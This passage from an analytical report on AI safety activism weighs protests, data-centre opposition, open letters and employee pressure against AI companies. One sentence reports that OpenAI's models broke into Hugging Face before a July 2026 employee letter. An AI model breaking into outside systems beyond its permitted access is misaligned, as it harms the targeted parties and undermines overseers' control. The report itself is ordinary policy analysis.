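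Few of the new recruits have marched. If 20,000 people signed up, at most about one in twenty came to the November rally, which drew roughly 1,000 people. A steep drop is normal, since signing up takes little effort and a rally in central London takes up a Saturday, but membership figures are a poor guide to how many people a group can bring to a protest.

Protests may still have made later change more likely. Social Change Lab argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?* that shocking events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as the Chernobyl disaster did for the anti-nuclear movement. PauseAI's leaders similarly argue for organising early, so that people have a group to join in a crisis. They also say that a member of the European Parliament told them in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. PauseAI had built its network in more than 15 countries on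 less than $600,000 over three years, so even a modest contribution to policy would make it good value for money.

The British climate movement shows how hard it is to tell whether protests changed policy. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London for over a week, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June the government made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. The protesters plausibly prompted the declaration, which was not binding. But work on the law began before the protests, when ministers asked their climate advisers for a new target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The group had also demanded net zero by 2025, so at most it could claim to have made an existing plan easier to pass.

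Economists have used rainfall to test more cleanly whether protests work. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home whatever the local politics, so it varied the size of the rallies roughly at random. The dry places had larger rallies and later gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. A protest can therefore change what politicians do, at least when the protesters also organise locally afterwards and have a party to vote for. AI protesters don't yet have such a party in Britain or the United States.

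### What news of disruptive protest does to opinion

Most people learn about protests from the news. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) describes preliminary results from a randomised trial of that coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They gave each article to about 26 people, then compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none. Many of the articles were about Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads.

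Reading an article raised the share of people who named the environment among Britain's top problems from 13% to 26%. Support for three climate policies, including an end to sales of new petrol cars by 2035, rose from 47% to 50%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell from 54% to 49%. The researchers detected no change in concern about climate change or in what people intended to do.

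The large rise is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just read about an environmental protest will have the environment in mind. The fall in environmentalist identity could matter more if it lasts, since people who call themselves environmentalists are more likely to act. Vandeweerdt suspects that some readers meant only that they were unlike the protesters in the article. When twelve colleagues were asked which effect mattered more, six leaned towards the gain in policy support, one towards the loss of identity, and five thought it too uncertain to say.

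A small gain in policy support is useful to an AI group that wants a law, but less useful to one that needs volunteers, because readers became no more willing to act. Nobody has repeated the trial with articles about AI, a subject on which most readers have weaker views. The results also don't show how reading many articles, rather than one, affects a person.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

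Disruptive protesters may annoy the public and still help their more moderate allies, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments in which people read about a movement with a moderate and a radical faction. When the radicals used disruptive tactics, readers supported the moderates more, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect.

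There is some evidence of the same thing outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, several of them from Social Change Lab, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group, so other news that month could explain part of this small rise.

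Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group concluded that it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that it had made insulation a prominent issue, and that more moderate groups then used this attention to win policy changes. Rogers also warned that violence can taint a whole movement.

The best-known evidence on that danger comes from American civil rights protests. Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election, while non-violent protests had helped the cause, especially when the police attacked them. Race shaped those reactions, so the figures don't apply to AI protests, but violence would probably still reduce support and non-violent protest increase it.

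In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because a senior member of Stop AI had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. A moderate group gains from a radical one only if the public can tell them apart, and someone who has barely heard of either could easily confuse Stop AI with PauseAI. PauseAI's ban on illegal acts and its policy of publicly breaking with anyone who advocates violence are therefore useful as well as principled. Hunger strikes and doorway sit-ins are different from threats, though news reports may not always distinguish between them.

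### The claim that 3.5% is enough

Activists often say that no government can withstand a movement once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who worked with Maria Stephan on a list of 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones (53% against 26%). Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign on the list had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

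These campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or break away from a state. In the Philippines in 1986, enormous crowds protected soldiers who had turned against Ferdinand Marcos, and he fled. Rulers like Marcos depend on soldiers, police and officials to obey orders, and a large enough crowd includes those people's friends and relatives. An AI company depends on its engineers, investors and customers, who may live in another country. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the size of the November rally. Even if they all marched, few of them could stop work at an American laboratory by refusing to cooperate.

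An employee who defies an AI company is the closest equivalent to a soldier who disobeys orders. In 2018, a few thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and their protest led the company not to renew the contract. No street march about AI has clearly changed a developer's conduct.

The figure also has weaker statistical support than its use as a slogan suggests. Few campaigns have reached 3.5%, and most successful ones never came near it. The campaigns that did reach it usually had the sympathy of a much larger part of the population, which may be the real reason they won. Chenoweth has since cautioned that the figure is a rule of thumb about the past, and has identified exceptions. In Bahrain, more than 6% of the population joined the uprising that began in 2011, and the monarchy crushed it with foreign troops.

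Movements for new policies have sometimes reached the threshold too. Organisers estimated that 170,000 New Zealanders, about 3.5% of the country, joined a climate strike on 27 September 2019. Parliament passed the Zero Carbon Act, a law to cut emissions, less than six weeks later, but the government had introduced the bill in May. The strike may have strengthened support for the bill, which might have passed anyway.

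Irreplaceable's preferred precedent is a protest well below the threshold. About a million people, or 0.4% of Americans, gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Irreplaceable says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". President Reagan had proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons the month before the march. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but neither country froze its arsenal. The treaty that abolished a class of missiles came in 1987, five years after the march, when Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. The marchers probably made arms control more attractive to American politicians.

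### Small crowds and how to enlarge them

Small protests may do harm if they persuade politicians that few people care. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian elected officials versions of a television report about a demonstration, varying the protesters' numbers, unity, apparent respectability and apparent commitment. Numbers and unity had the most effect on the officials' views and on what they said they would do. A rally of two dozen people outside OpenAI could therefore leave a member of Congress less worried about AI than no rally at all, but the experiment didn't test this because it compared protests only with one another.

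Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation from the international network, says the numbers are low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Miller argues that small protests lead to larger ones. London's protests support this so far, having grown from two people in 2023 to a few dozen, then 300, then possibly 1,000. But alarming news may have caused more of the growth than the earlier marches did, and four data points are too few to establish a trend.

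Organisers can at least learn which invitations work. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised Facebook trial that reached more than 350,000 users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. In the week before a local talk, each user saw one of six advertisements. The text either told people to act, with the phrase "don't stand by idly", or politely asked them to. The picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. Urgent instructions did better than polite requests, and they did best with the flood picture. Pictures of protest, which Extinction Rebellion normally uses, did less well.

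In an interview headed *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026) suggested that people stop believing in an emergency when it comes with a polite request, because the two don't match. Of the cities studied, Birmingham responded most and Cardiff least, even though Cardiff has the higher flood risk, and organisers were advised to test each place separately.

Even the best advertisement drew few clicks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026)*, notes that about 2% of people clicked on it in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two. If 10,000 people saw it, 2% clicked and one in ten of those came to the talk, 20 new people would attend. The one in ten is a guess, because the researchers could not measure attendance, and some people may have clicked out of curiosity or annoyance. An escaped model also leaves nothing to photograph, so AI groups lack an obvious equivalent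 of the flood picture.

A friend may be better than an advertisement at persuading someone to join a protest. In 1964 hundreds of northern students volunteered for Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Doug McAdam compared 720 who went with 239 who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends who were also going and more experience of activism. Someone who wants a larger march could start by inviting three people they know and offering to travel with them.

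### Mixed demands and capture

Unity, the other quality that impressed the Belgian officials, is harder for a broad coalition to show. At the February march, speakers covered extinction, jobs, children, art and the power of technology companies. Irreplaceable's page combines warnings that AI could kill everyone with complaints about stolen work, surveillance and the climate. A politician could satisfy such a crowd with a copyright bill that does nothing about the risk of extinction.

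Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI, argued at the march that if people with such different concerns all want AI to slow down, "maybe it's time to listen." That argument depends on them actually agreeing about slowing down. PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people at the assembly after the march had come to support a pause, but one attendee remembered tables of people listing their own worries and nobody changing their mind. The organisers had agreed on the call for a pause beforehand.

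Anton Leicht, the critic of mass organising, goes further and expects other people to capture such a movement. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, thinks people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the careful ones, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI's experience suggests the danger is real. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms.

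Another threat is that inexperienced organisers might stir up a great deal of public anger, which companies skilled at shaping laws might then use for their own ends. Critics point to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain American railways and which, according to some historians, the railways came to use against their competitors. Similarly, large AI developers might support a ban on dangerous research that exempts their own "safety" work.

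PauseAI's leaders reply that public anger about AI is growing anyway, and that without an organised group, someone worse will channel it. To help keep local branches on message, PauseAI has them sign up to a common set of positions, and its international office can withdraw their right to use the name. It also tells volunteers to bring conversations with politicians back to catastrophic risk. PauseAI cannot control what a legislature does with a bill, so it also relies on policy groups such as ControlAI to have a text ready and to notice when someone inserts an exemption.

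Disagreements among supporters are less of a problem for Pull the Plug, because its central demand is for citizens' assemblies, which are a way to settle them. The group's *Let People Control AI* lists a public meeting on the afternoon of the 5 December march to discuss the results of what the group calls the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. However, Parliament has no duty to follow an assembly's recommendations, and Transformer notes that earlier movements that called for assemblies on climate and economics rarely made much progress. Six parliamentary committees commissioned a citizens' assembly on climate change, which in 2020 recommended a tax on frequent flyers, among many other measures, but no government has introduced one.

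## Local opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres often lead to a formal decision, while marches about AI rarely have. This is because each campaign concerns a specific building and site, and the developer usually needs local officials to vote for the project. Those officials meet in public, and some won their seats by a few hundred votes. A county board can reject the building where a company would train a new AI model, although no American official has to approve the training itself.

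### The approvals a data centre needs

The rules differ between states, but a large data centre typically needs several approvals, and residents can try to influence each of them.

| Approval | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning change | A planning commission advises, then the council or county board votes | Write to members early, speak at the hearing, propose limits on noise or water use |
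| Tax breaks and bonds | The council or county board | Oppose the deal even if the zoning allows the building |
| Power supply | The utility, often with a state commission's consent | File comments or apply to become a formal party to the case |
| Air and water permits | A state agency | Comment on the draft permit, testify at a hearing |
| Appeal | A court, or the voters where state law allows a referendum | Sue or collect signatures before the deadline, which is often short |

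Zoning usually gives residents their best chance of stopping a data centre. If a developer wants to build on farmland, the council has wide discretion to keep it as farmland. If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer may need only technical approvals, and the council can lose in court if it refuses a plan that meets its rules.

Agencies decide the later permits on narrower grounds. An air-quality agency, for example, compares a project's emissions with legal limits and can't refuse a permit just because residents dislike AI. Petitions help mainly by showing officials how many people object. The Pennsylvania petition with over 1,800 signatures may have swayed officials or the developer, but it had no legal force.

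Hearings about electricity attract less attention, although they affect everyone's bills. A utility may have to build power lines and substations for a data centre, and a state commission often decides how much of the cost other customers will pay. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Whether it does depends on the contract. A large customer that pays its full share can lower other people's bills by helping to cover the grid's fixed costs.

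### Caledonia: a project that Microsoft withdrew

In 2025 Microsoft wanted to build a data centre on 244 acres in Caledonia, a village in south-eastern Wisconsin, and needed the village to rezone the land. The plan first appeared under the code name Project Nova, and residents learned only later that Microsoft was behind it. Many residents spoke against the plan at public meetings. Microsoft withdrew in October, before the village board took a final vote, citing the community's reaction.

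Microsoft's explanation is believable, even though companies like to appear considerate, because the application was still moving forward when the company dropped it. The residents won within months, much faster than any of the campaigns for state AI laws, and no official had to reject the application.

Microsoft said it would look for another site in the region. In January 2026 the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, where the company was already building a very large AI campus, approved Microsoft's plans for 15 more data centres. Microsoft might have wanted those buildings anyway, so the approval doesn't prove that the Caledonia project moved there. The campaign protected Caledonia, as residents had asked, but it did not leave Microsoft short of places to build.

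### Project Jupiter: approved in 24 days

Project Jupiter is a data centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico. In August 2025 its developers asked the county to issue up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds. The county would not spend or owe that money. STACK Infrastructure (2025), one of the developers, explained that the bonds lower a project's taxes, while the developer pays for construction and makes guaranteed annual payments to the county. KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners approve Borderplex IRBs amid public outcry* put those payments at a flat $12 million a year in place of normal property tax.

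Commissioners first approved the project by 4 votes to 1 on 26 August, at the same meeting where it was first proposed. *BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center* (Salas, 2025) describes opponents holding handmade signs, one of which read "You can't drink data". The nearby city of Sunland Park called for a delay (KRWG, 2025). The commissioners still approved the project on 19 September, again by 4 to 1, after five hours of public comment. Residents had 24 days between the two votes to understand one of the largest private investments ever proposed in the state, find allies and change two commissioners' minds.

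The campus's power supply may be a greater environmental problem than its water use, which dominated the signs. NMSU Round Up reported that the four data centres would use 7.2 million gallons of water a year once running, or about 20,000 gallons a day, roughly what 65 American households use. The campus will generate its own electricity, and D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* that it is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, the state's largest city.

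After the vote, opponents turned to the courts. In June 2026 a judge dismissed one lawsuit but let the plaintiffs refile it, and an open-government group brought its own case, as KSFR's *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit* (2026) reported. In August the state's Supreme Court paused both the air permit and the use of a well that had supplied the construction site. The Center for Biological Diversity, which had requested the order, celebrated it in *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026). After 25 days, on 17 September, the court unanimously rejected the challenges and lifted its stay on the air permit, Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

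The permit process produced one concession. Three days before the public hearing in October, Oracle and the company building the power plant proposed a design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%, or more than 3 million tons a year. In their press release, WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, they credited both technical questions from state regulators and comments from the public, so residents can claim only part of the result. The original figure was also a legal maximum, which the plant might never have reached. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported that people were still arguing over the permit's timetable at the end of October, while crews worked on the site.

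### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most national figures on this movement come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It has tracked local opposition since 2023 and adds up the announced value of the projects affected. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) confirms that it is the source of the often-repeated figures of $156 billion for 2025 and $130 billion for early 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter of 2026.

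| Period | Value blocked or delayed | Projects | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | $64 billion | Not given | 142 in 24 states |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | Not given | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | At least 75 | 833 in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 45 | 843 in 49 states |

These totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch listed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. Its summary for early 2026, *Q1 2026* (2026), gives only the combined figure of $130 billion. If 28% of that was blocked, as in the first report, the blocked projects were worth about $37 billion.

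The dollar values are less reliable than the number of projects. Developers announce what they hope to spend over many years. El Chuqueño's *Taxes, Tax Breaks and a Texas Two-Step* says Project Jupiter's $165 billion would be spread over 20 years, yet that figure is more than the total for any quarter in the table. Data Center Watch calls itself nonpartisan, but it sells its detailed reports, and developers and investors, its likely customers, will pay more for them if the opposition looks serious. Signature totals can also mislead. TechSpot reports that one petition against a Tennessee project gathered more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of all those counted.

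*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) describes a stricter count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Relae found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects, worth an estimated $64 billion, between July and September 2026, compared with seven in the same months of 2025. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are the hardest to attribute, because a developer facing local opposition may also drop a project because it can't get electricity or a tenant.

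### Moratoria and the votes of November 2026

Some places have temporarily stopped approving any data centres, rather than fighting projects one at a time. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several of these moratoria. In June, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031 over concerns about its water supply, although nobody had proposed one there.

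New York has a year-long statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that the biggest cloud companies use. Maine nearly had one earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState reports that campaigners in many places then turned to local ballot measures. A moratorium is a rule in force, the fourth level of result, but it is usually temporary. Officials use the time to write rules on noise, water and electricity, and companies that meet those rules may then be able to build.

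*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November 2026. They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, all three in Maine. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

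The score of 40 to 1 overstates how united the country is, because these measures mostly reach the ballot where residents have already organised, and 21 of the 40 results came from Ohio. Nine of the 40 were also non-binding statements of opinion. The other 31 had practical consequences, far more than national polls about AI have had.

Some measures give residents a say without banning data centres. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings on the city-owned site of a former General Motors factory. According to Ballotpedia, a group called No Janesville Data Center responded with an initiative requiring a public vote on any project there costing more than $450 million. The initiative passed, so the developer can build the campus only if voters approve it. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of hyperscale data centres to provide financial guarantees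 to get certain tax breaks.

### The case for building

Supporters of data centres argue that opponents ignore what a poor county gains. The New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) expected the campus that became Project Jupiter to support local businesses, improve roads and schools, and broaden the tax base. The developers promised thousands of construction and operations jobs. According to an early presentation, the data centres themselves would provide 700 permanent jobs.

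The $165 billion investment works out to one permanent job for every $236 million. A factory costing the same would employ far more people, but nobody had offered the county one. The value of the tax deal also depends on the alternative. The deal brings in $12 million a year, about $55 per county resident, which is much less than full property tax on the campus would. But if the developers would have gone elsewhere without the discount, the county gains $12 million a year, minus what it spends on extra roads and services. Commissioners have to guess whether a developer's threat to leave is genuine, and the developer knows more about that than they do.

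Some supporters of data centres argue that America needs them quickly to keep its lead over China in AI. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. Local businesses tend to be more sympathetic to residents. During a campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said the state should not "slam the door on major technology investment", but it also accepted in *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) that the frustration had real causes.

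### Whether refusals slow frontier developers

Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips to train their models, and the chips need buildings and power. If enough communities refused to host data centres, development would slow. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity because the largest proposed sites are meant for training and running AI models.

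So far there is little sign of that. In October 2026, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that the biggest cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions. *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that most projects planned for 2027 are already progressing and that those planned for 2028 or later face more regulatory risk. Restrictions that mainly affect these later projects would come too late to help much if dangerous AI systems arrive within two or three years.

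Developers can also adapt. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and kept its plan to build just outside the city. Companies can build abroad too, and OpenAI and its partners are already building a large campus in Abu Dhabi.

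Other causes of delay make the effect of local opposition hard to isolate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, and listed power constraints, scarce grid equipment and local resistance as reasons. A developer loses very little when opponents block a site that would have waited two years for electricity anyway.

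Suppose refusals block one in five of a company's new sites and each replacement takes a year to find. The company would have 80% of the new computing capacity it had planned for that year. It could still train its most advanced model on schedule by cutting back on free chatbots or video generation, because it decides how to divide its computers. The delay might raise prices for customers before it slowed the work that worries people most.

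A national moratorium would be harder for developers to avoid than a local one, and McLaren links to a report that some leading House Democrats want one. The pause could reduce the risk of losing control of AI if Congress used it to require independent testing or negotiate limits with China. If Congress did nothing, developers would have fewer computers for a while, then face the same lack of rules.

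### Residents' aims and possible alliances

People who oppose data centres mostly do so for reasons other than the future of AI. Data Center Watch's first report lists concerns about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. After the November votes, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) described worries about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) added pollution and noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over these issues for years. *'We're not for sale'* (AFP, 2026) interpreted the results more broadly, as anger about the AI boom that crosses party lines. The same voter could have both local concerns and anger about the AI boom, but the result of a zoning vote can't show which of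 these motivated people.

Environmental harm mobilised the most people in the British trial, but a company can satisfy many residents by installing quieter fans or recycling cooling water, and neither reduces the risk of losing control of AI. Even so, a few alliances between the two causes have begun to form. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres so that democracy could catch up with AI. In Britain, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched together on 5 December 2026 for controls on both AI and data centre growth. But the national organisations that Data Center Watch describes as joining local American campaigns concentrate on energy, water, land and electricity bills, as did the November measures.

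AI safety groups that want to work with residents would have to offer something useful for the local fight, such as a lawyer for the utility hearing or help reading a tax agreement. They should be careful about what they ask for in return, because a county that can make a developer limit noise would still struggle to make one promise independent tests of AI models. This is partly because zoning law covers land use and partly because the company that builds a data centre often just rents it out. Residents who already know their state legislator from a zoning dispute could more usefully ask that legislator to support a bill requiring such tests.

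## Open letters, a boycott and lawsuits aimed at AI companies

People can also pressure AI companies directly by signing an open letter, cancelling a subscription or suing. A company can ignore a letter or wait for a boycott to fade, but it has to respond to a lawsuit.

### Three public letters, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. According to Longterm Wiki, the letter argues that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects ...". More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

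No laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule and thought the letter lacked technical detail. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, before the letter came out, and it released a chatbot that November. Within a year Google and Anthropic both had models that rivalled GPT-4. The letter got much attention, which is the first level of result, but no one can trace any higher level of result to it.

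In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific request for action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech that September. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. The statement probably made such concerns more respectable, and ControlAI still uses it to open briefings. But the British government had already taken up the issue. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, discussed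 "existential threats" with the same three company heads six days before the statement appeared.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% preferred the status quo.

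A year later no country had banned superintelligence. The closest attempt was Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, which the government rejected. The three company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence, which required nothing of them, did not sign the new statement. It called for a halt to work that their companies were competing to finish.

Climate scientists have had similar experiences. More than 15,000 scientists signed a "warning to humanity" in 2017, and global carbon dioxide emissions were higher two years later. An open letter rarely triggers any formal procedure, so its target loses little by not replying. A petition on the UK Parliament's website is slightly better, because the government responds to any that reaches 10,000 signatures and a committee considers a debate on any that reaches 100,000.

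### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter. They warned that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress across the industry, they wrote, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

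The signatories did not ask for a pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them didn't want one but did want the option later. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, so the tools for a pause would have to include a way for a neutral party to check that every company had slowed at the same time.

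akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. Signing seems to have felt risky to some employees, since almost a quarter withheld their names, though a few may just value their privacy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, as thezvi records. The letter was therefore more an appeal from employees and executives to the government than from employees to their bosses. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with one another, which is possible because the request is so general.

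It is too early to say what the letter will achieve in its first year. In early September the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The federal government did less. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported in mid-November that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he was open to more guardrails.

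### Company leaders who ask to be slowed down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

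Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit its established companies. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. A $10 million test is a nuisance to Google but could ruin a start-up, and Willison notes that Anthropic also wants a crackdown on "distillation", in which competitors train their models on another model's answers. However, a waiting period between models would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up. A better measure of the companies' sincerity is whether they support a specific bill that would cost them money. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the most powerful models should need a licence, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the next year.

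Some safety campaigners distrust the companies for the opposite reason. JB Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained that the companies "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation, and then cry for help". On this view, companies that believe their own warnings should already have stopped.

American competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to stop. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. A court may not accept that public statements amount to an agreement, but American courts don't excuse agreements between competitors just because they serve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from engineers who argued that competing on price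 would lead to dangerous buildings. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, which gives the companies an honest reason to ask for one.

The executives' statements are useful to citizens mainly as evidence. Constituents can now quote the people building AI when they write to legislators about losing control of it, and plaintiffs can quote them in lawsuits.

### Employees who threaten to leave, and those who do

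Employees have leverage that members of the public lack, because a frontier developer depends on a few hundred people whom it would struggle to replace. The clearest example comes from OpenAI, though it had nothing to do with safety rules. After the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. Investors also wanted him back, but the company could hardly have operated if its staff had left.

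Employees have not used the same threat to make a company safer. In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, headed "We Will Not Be Divided", to urge their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept its military contract. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its managers could assume most would stay whatever happened.

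An employee who resigns loses influence inside the company but can speak more freely. PauseAI UK's director attributed the group's surge in sign-ups in September 2026 to Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If they all did, the companies would lose some legitimacy and some recruits, but the people still testing the models would be those least worried about them.

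Former employees have won one clear change at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company told departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, was among those who spoke about it. OpenAI dropped the condition within days and released former staff from their promises. California's SB 53 now also protects some employees who report serious risks.

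### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

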